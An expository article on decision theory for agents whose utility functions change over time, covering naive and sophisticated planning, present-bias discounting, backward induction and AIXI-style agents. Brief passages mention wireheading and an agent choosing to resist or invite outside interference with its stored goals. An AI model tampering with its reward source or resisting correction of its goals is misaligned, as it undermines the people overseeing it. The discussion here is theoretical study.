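# Self-modification and changing utility functions in agents that make decisions in sequence

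## What it means for an agent's utility function to change

Decision theory usually studies an agent with a single utility function that stays the same while the agent acts. The function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. But many agents have utility functions that can change. Someone who loves the city at twenty-five may want a quiet village at fifty, and a program's goal, if stored in memory, can be overwritten by the program itself or by a programmer. Such an agent has to choose now, even though its later choices and judgments may follow a different standard. Economists, philosophers and theorists of artificial agents have studied how it should choose, and some of their disagreements come from using "utility function" and "change" in different senses.

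### Histories, policies and utilities

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a compact version of the usual formal setting. At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and then receives an observation o_t from its environment. The history h is the record so far, (a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t). A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, including those that never occur. Since the agent doesn't know what it will observe after acting, it also needs a probability ρ(o | ha) for each observation o that could follow action a after history h.

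An agent's history contains everything it ever learns about an outcome, so Hibbard treats histories as the outcomes and lets u(h) be the utility of history h. To compare two actions, the agent calculates the expected utility of each by multiplying the utility of every history that might result by its probability and adding up the products. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences among gambles fit some utility function in this way exactly when they meet four conditions, including transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so an agent that replaces u with 3u + 5 makes all the same choices, and nothing of interest about it has changed.

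Often the utility of a history is a sum over its steps. Hibbard writes the value of a history as

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max_a v(ha), where v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao).

The agent adds the utility of the present step to the value of its best next action, which is multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The value of that action is an average over the observations that might follow, each of which leads to a new history with its own value. The recursion runs to the last step or, if there is none, until the discount makes the remaining terms negligible. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) presents a simpler formula from economics, Paul Samuelson's 1937 model. In it, the utility of a lifetime of consumption is Σ_t δ^(t−1) · u(c_t), where c_t is consumption at date t and δ is the discount factor. The utility of a date depends only on consumption at that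 date, so memories and anticipation don't count, whereas Hibbard's u(h) can depend on everything that has happened up to the step it scores.

Adding up the utility of each step can give odd results when a choice affects how many steps there will be. A 2024 essay, *Aggregating utility across time*, compares a long life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a short life of one stage worth 10. The long life wins, 11 to 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage ought to be a harmless change of scale, but it makes the short life win, 8 to −11. The essay proposes assigning a utility to the whole sequence and dropping the assumption that it splits into stages. For artificial agents, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also assigns a utility to each possible interaction history. It does this by extending AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited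 computing power, and recovers the usual recursive value function as a special case.

### A series of selves

An agent whose utility function may change is easier to analyze as a series of selves. A self is the agent at one decision step, with the utility function it has then (u_1 at step 1, u_2 at step 2, and so on). When the agent decides at step t, its current utility function is u_t.

An agent's utility function has changed between two times if its earlier and later selves rank something differently. The comparison should use complete histories that are identical up to the later time and differ only afterwards. If the earlier function u_1 and the later function u_2 rank all such histories, and all gambles over them, in the same order, any difference between the functions is only notation. If they rank even one pair differently, the earlier self has a reason to care which self will be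 choosing. Shefrin covers changes in how people weigh the present against the future, how they trade one good against another, and which risks they accept.

Behaviour that varies over time is weak evidence that an agent's utility function has changed. A man who eats porridge every morning and soup every evening may have a single utility function over whole days that ranks porridge followed by soup highest. Discounting is a harder case because the value of a reward does change as time passes. Suppose a reward of 10 is due on day 10 and a reward of 15 on day 12, and the agent can have only one. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, then the two are worth about 3.5 and 4.2 on day 0, and 10 and about 12.2 on day 10. Both values have grown, but their ratio is the same, and the agent prefers the later reward throughout.

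Now suppose the agent divides each reward by one plus the number of days still to wait. On day 0 the rewards are worth about 0.91 and 1.15, so the agent prefers the later one. On day 10 they are worth 10 and 5, so it prefers the earlier one. The formula has not changed, but the agent's utility function has, because the agent now ranks the same two futures in the opposite order. Shefrin makes the same distinction with a "relativity principle", a term borrowed from physics, under which a change matters when the relations among events differ from one point of view to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward from a distance, then switch to a smaller one as it draws near.

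A run of choices that ends badly also doesn't show that an agent's preferences have changed. The same encyclopedia entry describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each move looks worth making, but the high settings are excruciating. He can end up at a setting he finds unacceptable, even though his preferences haven't changed. Those preferences are intransitive, so he has no utility function that could change.

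### Learning what to value

Learning looks even more like a change in the utility function. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts with several candidate utility functions instead of one. It assigns each candidate u a probability P(u | h) given the history h, and scores a history by the weighted average Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h). The weights shift as the agent makes observations. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, describes this agent as having a "mutable value system" and gives the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to either a customer's workplace or their home.

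An example with made-up numbers shows why "mutable" is misleading. Suppose one candidate utility function gives 1 if the sandwich reaches the workplace and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for the home. With no evidence, each has probability 0.5. The drone can ask the customer, and the answer raises the matching candidate's probability to 0.9. A history in which the drone asks, hears "home" and flies home then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The score is 0.1 if it hears "home" but flies to the workplace, and 0.5 if it flies to either place without asking.

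All of these scores exist before the drone takes off. Hibbard's argument is that the weighted average

u′(h) = Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

is itself a utility function, and one that never changes, so an agent with this one fixed function is equivalent to Dewey's. When the drone hears "home" it finds out which branch of the table it is on, and the table stays as it was. The self that asked already agreed with what the later self does with the answer, which is also why asking was worthwhile.

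The reduction depends on Dewey's agent scoring each future with the weights that would hold if that future came about. Suppose the drone instead used today's weights for every future and recalculated them after each observation. Before asking, it would score every delivery at 0.5, so it would have no reason to ask. After hearing "home", it would rank the home above the workplace, though it had ranked them equal before, so its utility function would have changed. Hibbard's own designs recompute the utility function as the agent's model of the world improves and as human values develop, and he describes these updates as part of the agent's definition, not actions it chooses to maximise utility. The argument also doesn't establish whether u′ is a good function to have. If the drone could raise the probability of whichever candidate was easier to satisfy, u′ would give those histories high scores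 and the drone would pursue them.

### From changing tastes to rewritable programs

Real changes have three main sources: drift that the agent can foresee, interference from outside, and the agent's own acts. Economists began with drift. Their standard model assumes that a person weighs the present against the future at seventy just as at twenty. Robert Strotz thought this was plainly false of many people. Some put off unpleasant tasks day after day, while others restrict their own future choices, for instance by joining Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest. Shefrin traces the first formal treatment of the subject to Strotz's 1956 paper, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz let the discount on a future date depend on its distance from the present, so that the whole schedule of discounts moves forward with the person. Unless the discount shrinks value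 by the same proportion for every extra day, the person's selves at different times disagree. This change comes from the passage of time alone, and anyone who knows the schedule can predict it.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post about giving AIXI a utility function in place of its rewards, Anja Heinisch pointed out that any real machine stores its utility function in memory. This memory can change by accident, because programmers are correcting a mistake, or because the agent is trying to "wirehead", that is, to get high scores by tampering with whatever produces them. The source of a change affects what the agent can decide. Drift happens whatever the agent does, so the agent can only prepare for it. The agent may be able to resist or invite interference. Self-modification is an action by which the agent changes its own later policy or utility function, and the agent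 has to score it like any other option. Heinisch considered only cases in which the agent knows which utility function it will have at each later time, though that function may depend on what the agent does before then.

Heinisch offered three rules for such an agent. Agent 1 pursues its present goals and acts as if it will keep pursuing them. Agent 2 maximises the utility it will experience at each step, measured by the function it has at that step. Agent 3 judges by the function it will have at the end. Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it prepares for opportunities that it predictably won't take, favoured Agent 2, and asked readers for objections. One reader replied that Agent 1 would surely allow for its expected changes when maximising "the time-summed (current) utility function", and so wouldn't buy options it would never use.

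"Time-summed" can mean two things here. For example, a woman might value a year of concerts at 5 and a year of gardening at 1, and know that these values will swap next year. She will go to concerts this year regardless, but she must choose now between a concert pass and a garden plot for next year. If she scores both years with her current function, the sum is Σ_i u_1(h_i), where h_i is the history up to year i, and the pass beats the plot by 10 to 6. If she scores each year with the function she has in that year, the sum is Σ_i u_i(h_i), and the plot wins by 10 to 6. The word "current" in the reply suggests that every step is scored with one function. But "allowing for expected changes" could mean either scoring the later years differently or only predicting what she will do in them. Commenters further down the thread were similarly confused until one of them noticed that the same symbol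 stood for the utility of the latest step in one set of formulas and of the whole sequence in the other.

Even if she scores both years by u_1, the pass may not be worth buying. If she assumes she will still love concerts, she buys it. If she foresees the swap, she expects not to use the pass, so it is worth nothing even by u_1. An agent whose utility function changes therefore has to decide which function to judge the future by and, separately, which function it expects to guide its later choices. The table sorts four agents by how they answer these two questions, and its last column gives the labels from the 2012 discussion.

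| Agent | What judges the future | Later choices it forecasts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The current function u_t | Those of later selves that still share u_t, which is wrong if the function changes | Agent 1 |
| Sophisticated | The current function u_t | Those that later selves will really make, by their own functions | Agent 4 |
| Experienced-sum | At each step, the function held at that step | Those of later selves that go on maximising the same sum | Agent 2 |
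| Final-utility | For the whole history, the function held at the end | Those of later selves with the same final function in view | Agent 3 |

A commenter on the original post added Agent 4, which judges by its current utility function while knowing that it will make later choices by a different one. The commenter compared it to a set of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game with one another. *Aggregating utility across time* combines the same two ideas in a philosophical argument: the preferences that matter at the first choice are the ones the agent has then, and it should treat its future self as it would treat someone else. Economists developed the idea as consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those that later selves will carry out.

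The experienced-sum and final-utility agents avoid this game with themselves. If the history determines which utility function the agent has at each step, then the experienced sum is a fixed function of the whole history, as is Dewey's weighted average. The same is true of the value that the final function assigns. Every self that follows the rule therefore ranks the possible futures in the same way, however often the function in memory changes. But such an agent may favor changes that its current function rates as bad, as Heinisch found with the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of maximal utility in exchange for giving up all future choice.

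## How an agent forecasts the choices of its later selves

Naive and sophisticated agents both judge the future by their current utility function. They differ only in what they expect their later selves to do, but that difference can make them act differently now. A reader of Heinisch's post devised a two-step game that shows how. The agent sends A or B at each step, and its utility function scores the pair of letters. Between the steps, a program overwrites the function in a way the agent could predict.

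| Letters sent | Score by u_1 | Score by u_2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | 10 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 1 |

The naive agent wants AA, so it sends A and expects to send A again. By step 2 it has u_2, which favours AB, so it sends B. The result, AB, is worth −1 by u_1, the lowest score in the u_1 column. The sophisticated agent first predicts what its later self will do. Under u_2, B is the better second letter whichever letter came first, so at step 1 the agent can only choose between AB and BB. It sends B and ends up with BB, which is worth 1 by u_1.

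The sophisticated agent could physically send A twice. The only obstacle is that the self that wants AA won't be choosing at step 2. When the reader asked whether Agent 1 was clever enough to send B, Heinisch assumed it wasn't, because it would not foresee its own actions.

A correct forecast doesn't always make the agent more cautious. Suppose the program overwrites the function only with probability p. Sending A first is then worth 10(1 − p) − p, or 10 − 11p. Sending B first is worth 1 in either case, because BB scores higher than BA under both functions. The sophisticated agent therefore sends A first if p is below 9/11, or about 0.82. At p = 0.5 it makes the same first move as the naive agent, but it expects a utility of 4.5 while the naive agent expects 10.

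### Working backwards from the last choice

The commenter who proposed Agent 4 tried to write its rule as a formula, and Heinisch corrected it. Let m be the last step, and let â_n(h) be the action that the self at step n will take after history h. The last self has nobody to forecast, so it simply maximises its own expected utility:

â_m(h) = argmax_a Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · u_m(hao).

Here "argmax_a" means the action a that makes the expression after it as large as possible. An earlier self, at step n, chooses

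â_n(h) = argmax_a Σ P(o_n, …, o_m) · u_n(h a o_n â_{n+1} o_{n+1} … â_m o_m).

The sum runs over every sequence of observations from step n to the end, and P is the probability of each sequence given the actions. The function u_n scores the whole history, but later selves will choose the later actions using u_{n+1}, …, u_m. The agent therefore has to solve the formula for step m first, then for step m − 1, and so on back to the present, which game theorists call backward induction.

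In the A/B game, the calculation at step 2 gives â_2(A) = B and â_2(B) = B. At step 1 the agent compares u_1(AB) = −1 with u_1(BB) = 1 and sends B.

The commenter's first formula was incomplete. Heinisch pointed out that a later self's action depends on everything done and observed before it, so the agent needs a separate forecast for each possible history. The commenter agreed, and also conceded that the sum had to cover all the observations in between, not just the next one.

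The calculation is simpler when the utility function is fixed, because each step can pass back a single number, the value of the best continuation. When the agent's selves value the same continuation differently, each step has to pass back the action the later self would choose, so that each earlier self can evaluate the consequences with its own utility function.

### Plans that later selves will carry out

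Economists had reached the same rule half a century earlier. Strotz described people who keep abandoning their own plans although nothing unexpected has happened. He called those who never notice this "spendthrifts." Those who do notice can try to bind their later selves, even at some loss. If that isn't feasible, Strotz advises consistent planning, which treats their future disobedience as a constraint, like a budget.

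Strotz compared this to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest brother divides the proceeds according to how much he values each brother's welfare. Everyone knows that one brother will die each year, the oldest first, and that the next will take over with different favourites. The present head could set up an irrevocable trust. Otherwise he can give his favourites extra now, because he knows they will be out of favour later. This second policy is consistent planning, which takes the successors' preferences as given and adjusts the present decision to them.

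Later economists turned the comparison into a formal game. In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), Lattimore and Hutter credit Robert Pollak's 1968 paper and a 1973 paper by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, among others, with using such games to show when Strotz's problem has a solution. The game has one player for each time step, who controls only the action at that step. A solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where, after any history, the self whose turn it is cannot do better by its own standard if it alone departs from the policy. If the game has a last step and no self is ever indifferent between two actions, backward induction finds the only such policy.

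### Discounting as a source of change

In the A/B game, the conflict between an agent's selves requires a program that rewrites its utility function. Discounting can cause such a conflict without one, as in the earlier choice between rewards on days 10 and 12. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor δ for each step of delay, avoids this because the relative weight of any two dates stays fixed as they approach.

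Strotz distinguished a date from its distance in time. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday. That weight stays the same as the day approaches, so it causes no conflict. If he gives the day more weight merely because it is getting closer, he may revise his plans.

However, exponential discounting fits people badly. Many people seem to value a pleasure today at least 1% more than the same pleasure tomorrow. Crawford (2015) calculates in the lecture slides *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I* that exponential discounting at 1% a day would shrink 100 units of utility a year from now to 2.6, so people who are slightly impatient about tomorrow would hardly care about next year.

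Experiments also suggest that people are most impatient when a reward is available immediately. In one that Crawford describes, 60% of very thirsty subjects chose juice now over twice as much juice in five minutes, but only 30% chose juice in 20 minutes over twice as much in 25. In another, 66% picked a "lowbrow" film such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* to watch that night, but only 29% picked one for the second Tuesday ahead. Crawford warns that doubts about whether a later reward will arrive can distort such choices, though he thinks the problem is probably worse in experiments with money.

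Economists often describe this pattern with the present-bias, or beta-delta, model. If r_t is the utility that a person gets in period t, then the person's current utility function in that period is

U_t = r_t + β · (δ·r_{t+1} + δ²·r_{t+2} + …).

The factor δ applies ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion, whether it is one day away or a hundred. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how one generation weighs the interests of the next, and David Laibson later applied it to the successive selves of a single person.

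Laibson (2018) illustrates this with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so that all future payoffs count half as much as present ones, however distant they are. Suppose a person with these values is thinking about exercising tomorrow, which will require an effort of 6 that day and bring a benefit of 8 the day after. Today the plan is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1, so she approves of it. Tomorrow it will be worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so she will refuse. Her β and δ will be the same, but the effort will then be in the present and count in full.

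A naive agent can put off exercising every day, always intending to start tomorrow. A sophisticated agent doesn't exercise either, but she doesn't expect to, so she won't buy running shoes for it.

The beta-delta model also fits some behaviour that an exponential model can explain only with extreme discounting. Crawford cites a study which found that the calorie intake of people who receive food stamps once a month fell by 10 to 15% between deliveries. An exponential model produces such a fall only if people discount the next year by 77%. The beta-delta model produces it with a daily β of 0.91 and no other discounting.

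### When a better forecast helps and when it hurts

Sophistication makes a larger difference when a person has to choose when to act. Suppose that someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 must do a chore once in the next four days, and that doing it will reduce her utility by 4 on day 1, 6 on day 2, 10 on day 3 or 16 on day 4. If she is naive, she compares 4 now with half of 6 and decides to wait until day 2. On day 2 she compares 6 with half of 10 and waits again. On day 3 she compares 10 with half of 16 and waits again, so she does the chore on day 4 and loses 16.

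If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards. She would put the chore off on day 3, so waiting on day 2 would mean a loss of 16 on day 4. On day 2 she counts that as a loss of 8, so she will do the chore then, at a loss of 6. On day 1 she foresees this and waits, because half of 6 is less than the 4 she would lose by doing the chore immediately. Her forecast leads her to do the chore on day 2 instead of day 4, which reduces her loss by 10.

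Now suppose the same numbers are rewards and she can take only one. The naive person waits on days 1 and 2 because she expects to take the 16. On day 3 she gives in and takes the 10, since half of 16 is only 8. The sophisticated person predicts that she would take the 10 on day 3. On day 2, waiting is therefore worth only half of 10, so she would take the 6. On day 1, waiting is then worth only half of 6, so she takes the 4.

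By the day-1 utility function, which both people share, the naive person's outcome is worth 5 and the sophisticated person's is worth 4, so the correct forecast has led to a worse result. The naive person gains because her day-2 self is also overconfident and waits. Each sophisticated self makes the best choice it can, given what the others will do, but this doesn't ensure that they do well together. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, found more generally that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people more likely to take rewards too soon.

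Most people presumably understand their own weaknesses only partly, so O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced partial naivety in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000). They write β for a person's true present bias and β̂ for the bias she expects to have in future. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, and a naive person has β̂ = 1. A partially naive person has β < β̂ < 1, so she knows that she will be tempted but underestimates how much. She forecasts her later selves' choices as if their bias were β̂, and then makes her current choice with her true bias β.

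In the exercise example, she expects to go tomorrow only if 8β̂ is greater than 6, that is, if β̂ is above 0.75. If her true β is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.7, she still correctly predicts that she will stay at home. If she believes it is 0.8, she makes the same mistaken plan as a fully naive person. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved a similar result for procrastination, that in any given situation severe delay requires a certain amount of naivety. But they also proved that for any amount of naivety, however small, there is some situation in which the person delays severely. Economists who assume full sophistication may therefore be wrong even about people who are almost fully sophisticated.

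Their model depends on strong assumptions about belief. The person is certain of β̂ although it is wrong, and she expects her future selves to believe it too. She also does not learn fully from experience. Someone who has postponed the same task fifty times has good evidence that her β̂ is too high, so in the model she must either ignore this evidence or accept it in general but still think this time will be different.

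### When the discount function changes with age

In the beta-delta model people apply the same schedule of discounts throughout their lives, always counting from the present. Lattimore and Hutter let the schedule itself vary, since children plan only months ahead while adults think about retirement. At time k the agent gives weight d^k_t to a reward that arrives at time t. Its selves agree in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

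d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

For its selves to agree, the agent may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but it must not change their ratios. The proof that this is necessary uses a choice between two rewards. Suppose that the self at time 1 gives a reward at time 20 half the weight of one at time 10, and that a later self, before time 10, gives it 0.8 of the weight. The agent can have either 0.65 at time 10 or 1 at time 20. The first self chooses the earlier reward because it values the later one at the equivalent of 0.5 at time 10, while the later self values it at 0.8 and chooses to wait. Whenever two selves have different ratios, they will disagree in this way if the later reward is 1 and the size of the earlier one lies between the two ratios.

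If the agent always counts its discounts from the present, only exponential discounting satisfies the condition, as Strotz found. But if the weights are attached to fixed dates, many other schedules satisfy it too. For example, an agent could give a reward at time t the weight 1/t². At time 1, it values a reward at the next step only a quarter as much as an immediate one, and at time 10, about 83% as much. The agent becomes far more patient, but its selves never disagree, because at time 1 it already valued a reward at time 11 about 83% as much as one at time 10.

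An agent that fails the condition and is naive about it can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, or wait and stop later for 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. At each step it sees a larger reward one step ahead, so it keeps waiting and never receives anything. An exponential discounter would wait for a while and then stop.

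Small violations do less harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a naive agent loses, by the standard of its first self, at most roughly the sum of the differences between each self's weights and the next self's. Rounding errors in an exponential schedule are therefore not a serious danger. But small differences add up over many steps, and Lattimore and Hutter built a case in which the loss nearly reaches this limit, so an agent whose discounting drifts a little at every step can still lose a lot.

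For an agent that knows its future weights, they recommend the game between selves. In their example, the first self gives weights 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at three successive steps. It can take a reward of 4 now and nothing afterwards, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 now and let the second self choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. The first self values these two paths at 5 and 9. But the second self gives weights 3 and 1 to the remaining steps, so it values the immediate 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6, and would take the immediate 3. The first self should therefore take the 4, which it values at 8, because taking 1 would lead to the path it values at 5.

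If the tempting 3 is reduced to a 1, the second self prefers to carry on, by 6 to 3, and the first self can get its 9. The first self now chooses the sequence 1, 1, 3 over the 4, although it chose the 4 before, when both were also available. Lattimore and Hutter used a pair of situations like these to prove that no single set of weights can reproduce the behaviour of some sophisticated agents. Such an agent's choice between two sequences can depend on a third that it never follows, which is also why it may give up reward to have an option removed.

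### Ties and missing plans

To use backward induction, an agent must predict what each later self will do, and it may be unable to when a later self's options are tied. If u_2 in the A/B game is changed to give AA a score of 10, the same as AB, the later self is indifferent after A. But the first self gets 10 or −1 depending on which letter the later self sends, so the two utility functions don't determine what the first self should do.

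A common remedy is to assume that later selves break ties in favour of earlier ones. Without this assumption, some problems have no solution. Suppose a smoker can promise tomorrow's self a reward for not smoking, and wants to pay as little as possible. Tomorrow's self will abstain for any reward above $5 and is indifferent at exactly $5. If an indifferent self smokes, there is no best plan, because the reward must be above $5 and any such reward could be reduced slightly and still work. If an indifferent self abstains, the best plan is to pay $5.

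The remedy can fail when there are more than two selves. Two earlier selves may want a third to break a tie in opposite ways, and however the third breaks it, one of them may be left with a choice like the smoker's. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) note, citing Peleg and Yaari among others, that Strotz's model is ill-defined for problems with more than two periods of choice. They trace this to the agent's complete lack of self-control. A tiny change in a tempting option can switch a later self from one action to another, so the value of a plan can jump.

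Lattimore and Hutter avoid the difficulty by allowing only finitely many actions and observations at each step. They also require that rewards in the distant future matter less and less. Under these conditions, they prove that an equilibrium policy always exists, even if the agent lives forever. They cut the future off after some number of steps, solve that shorter problem by backward induction, and repeat this with longer and longer horizons. Some of the resulting policies converge to a limit, which is an equilibrium of the original problem.

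The limit may not be the only equilibrium. The agent that cares about two steps and can stop for 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has exactly two equilibria. In one, it stops at any odd-numbered step it reaches, and in the other, at any even-numbered step. The first self does best to stop for 1/2 if the second self is going to wait, and to wait for 2/3 if the second is going to stop.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose the better equilibrium because it moves first. But the first self controls only its own action. If it waits and the second self expects the third to stop, the second will wait too, and the first will get nothing it cares about. To forecast correctly, the agent would have to know which equilibrium its later selves expect, and their utility functions don't contain that information. Lattimore and Hutter call the question surprisingly understudied, and count it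 as one more reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

### Agents that cannot contain a model of themselves

All these methods assume that the agent can work out what a later self would do. AIXI, the idealised agent that Heinisch started from, cannot do this. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to simpler programs. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those programs contains an exact copy of it. It treats its own actions as inputs to these programs, which it is free to pick at every future step. It therefore plans as though it will always choose the action that is best by its present calculation, which is what the naive agent assumes in the A/B game.

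Heinisch suggested one possible solution, though only as a "maybe". A real machine could run only a computable approximation of AIXI. If a simplified version of that approximation predicted the machine's behaviour well, the machine might, after many observations, come to treat the simplified version as part of its environment.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, presented by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues in 2023, defines an agent called Self-AIXI that learns about itself directly. It assigns weights to possible environments and to policies that might describe its own behaviour. Each time it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action. To choose its next action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took each possible action and then behaved as the weighted policies predict. AIXI instead searches through all future actions for the best ones.

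This is close to the sophisticated agent's rule, because the agent forecasts what it is likely to do, not what its present self would like it to do. Suppose Self-AIXI played the A/B game many times, scoring each pair by u_1 at step 1, and the program overwrote its utility function every time. It would see that it kept sending B at step 2. Once it put the probability of B after A above 9/11, and was confident that B would follow B, it would send B at step 1. Catt and colleagues don't consider agents whose rewards are redefined along the way, so this example goes beyond what they proved.

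"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that, with fixed rewards, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof needs a technical condition, which the paper conjectures holds except in some exotic cases. The paper also compares practical approximations of the two agents, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three test environments and equally well in the other two.

The convergence result doesn't carry over to an agent whose utility function changes. When rewards are fixed, AIXI correctly assumes that its later selves will pursue the same goals, so it makes sense for Self-AIXI to converge to AIXI's behavior. If u_1 is replaced by u_2, that assumption is false, so AIXI's plan is naive and a self-predicting agent does better by deviating from it.

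Self-AIXI also doesn't fully escape the problem of containing itself, because the set of policies it considers must include its own. Catt and colleagues suggest that one could add this policy to the set, and they leave a full investigation of such sets to future work. But the agent's policy depends on its self-model, so adding the policy to the set changes the self-model and may change the policy too. A suitable set must include the policy that the agent ends up with when it uses that set.

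Even with such a set, the agent learns about itself mainly from its past actions. If a program overwrites its utility function for the first time tomorrow, none of those actions came from the new function. The agent can foresee the change only if it has other evidence that the change is coming, or if it already gave enough weight to policies that switch at that point.

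## When an agent pays for an option it will never use

An agent that correctly forecasts its own later choices has no reason to pay for an option it is certain never to use, unless having the option changes what one of its selves does. If it forecasts those choices wrongly, it may pay for such options repeatedly. The dispute over Heinisch's Agent 1 arose because the two sides made different assumptions about what the agent forecasts.

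Heinisch and the reader who objected that Agent 1 wouldn't do such "dumb stuff" were both right, but about different kinds of agent. Heinisch was describing a naive agent, and the reader a sophisticated one.

### What each agent would pay

Suppose that before the first move of the A/B game, someone offers the agent a tool that raises the u_1 score of AA from 10 to 12 and changes nothing else. The naive agent expects to send AA, so it will pay up to 2 for the tool. It sends A, the program overwrites its utility function, and it sends B. The agent never uses the tool because it sent AB instead of AA. If it paid the full 2, its final u_1 score is −1 − 2 = −3.

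The sophisticated agent knows that its later self will send B whatever the first letter was. The tool doesn't affect the scores of AB or BB, so the agent still sends BB, scores 1 and pays nothing for the tool.

The exercise example works the same way. Today, the plan to exercise tomorrow is worth +1 to a person with β = 0.5. Suppose the plan requires a gym pass that she must buy today. If she is naive, she will pay up to 1 for it. Tomorrow, going will be worth −2 to her even though she has already paid, so she will stay at home. If she is sophisticated, she won't buy the pass. If she is partially naive, she will pay up to 1 when her expected bias β̂ is above 0.75, and nothing when it is below.

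The general result follows from the way a correct forecaster values its future. Suppose that at step n the agent can pay c, measured in its current utility, for an option x that will become available later. Without x, the policies of its later selves and the behaviour of the environment give each complete history h a probability P(h). The agent values this future at

Σ_h P(h) · u_n(h).

If no self will ever take x, and none will act differently because x is available, then adding x changes none of the probabilities, so the sum stays the same. Buying x therefore changes the agent's expected utility by exactly −c, and the agent should refuse any positive price, however much its later utility functions differ from u_n. This result assumes that paying doesn't alter later choices and that u_n depends only on what happens, not on what could have happened.

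A naive agent replaces P with the probabilities that would hold if its later selves still had its current utility function, u_n. If x would be the best choice by u_n at some later step, the agent expects to choose x and is willing to pay for that option. Its mistake is limited to options that u_n favours, because it won't pay for any others.

However, a wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) studies a consumer who divides her wealth over three periods and changes her mind about the last two. Suppose she has 12 units of wealth, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and consuming c in a period gives her a utility of ln c. She consumes 6 immediately whether she is naive or sophisticated. If she is naive, she plans to consume 3 in each of the other periods, but she will actually consume 4 and then 2. If she is sophisticated, she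 foresees this, but it gives her no reason to save more or less, because with logarithmic utility a different division of her savings changes their value by the same amount however much she saves.

Selden and Wei credit Robert Pollak with noticing this agreement in the logarithmic case, and they extend it to several other kinds of utility function. They show that such a consumer cannot be led to impoverish herself by trading at market prices. If she is naive, however, she can still lose by accepting a special offer. Suppose a bank sells the right to a bonus of 0.05 if she has at least 2.5 units left for the third period. She expects to have 3, so she will pay something for this right. Her later self won't give up enough consumption to earn such a small bonus, so she will never collect it.

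The experienced-sum agent also does not pay for options it will never use. Each of its selves maximises what remains of the same sum, so if the first self expects the second to leave an option unused, it has no reason to want that option used.

For example, if the woman who will prefer gardening next year is an experienced-sum agent, she buys the garden plot and pays nothing for a concert pass. In the A/B game, if only the completed pair is scored, an experienced-sum agent cares only about u_2. It sends AB for a score of 10 and gains nothing from a tool that improves AA according to u_1. The argument would fail if each self gave its own step extra weight, as in the beta-delta model, because successive selves would no longer share a sum.

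### Options that may turn out to be useful

People often pay for options they end up not using, and many of these purchases are sensible. A traveller who buys a refundable ticket and then makes the trip didn't need the refund, but she didn't know that when she bought the ticket. An agent that is unsure about its future tastes may also have good reason to pay for an option it ends up not using.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank "opportunity sets", from which they will later choose one item. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and he allowed two sets combined to be better than either one alone. A person who already knows which item she will want has no reason to prefer the combined set to each of the two original sets, because her favourite item is in one of them, and that set would be just as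 good.

A person who is unsure of her future tastes can value a set M by

V(M) = Σ_s P(s) · max_{x in M} U(x, s).

Here s is a taste she might turn out to have, P(s) is its probability, and U(x, s) is the value of item x if she has that taste. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she will develop a taste for an extra item, which would then be worth 20 more to her than anything else in the set. Otherwise she won't want it. The item adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the value of the set, so she should be willing to pay up to 2 for it, even though there is a 90% chance she won't use it.

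This formula assumes that the person judges outcomes by whichever taste she turns out to have. A sophisticated agent may not do so, because it judges its later choices by its current function. Suppose the program in the A/B game overwrites the agent's function with probability 0.5. The sophisticated agent then sends A first, and the tool adds 2 to its score only if its function is not overwritten. The tool is therefore worth 1 to this agent, although the agent won't use it half the time. The naive agent would still value it at 2.

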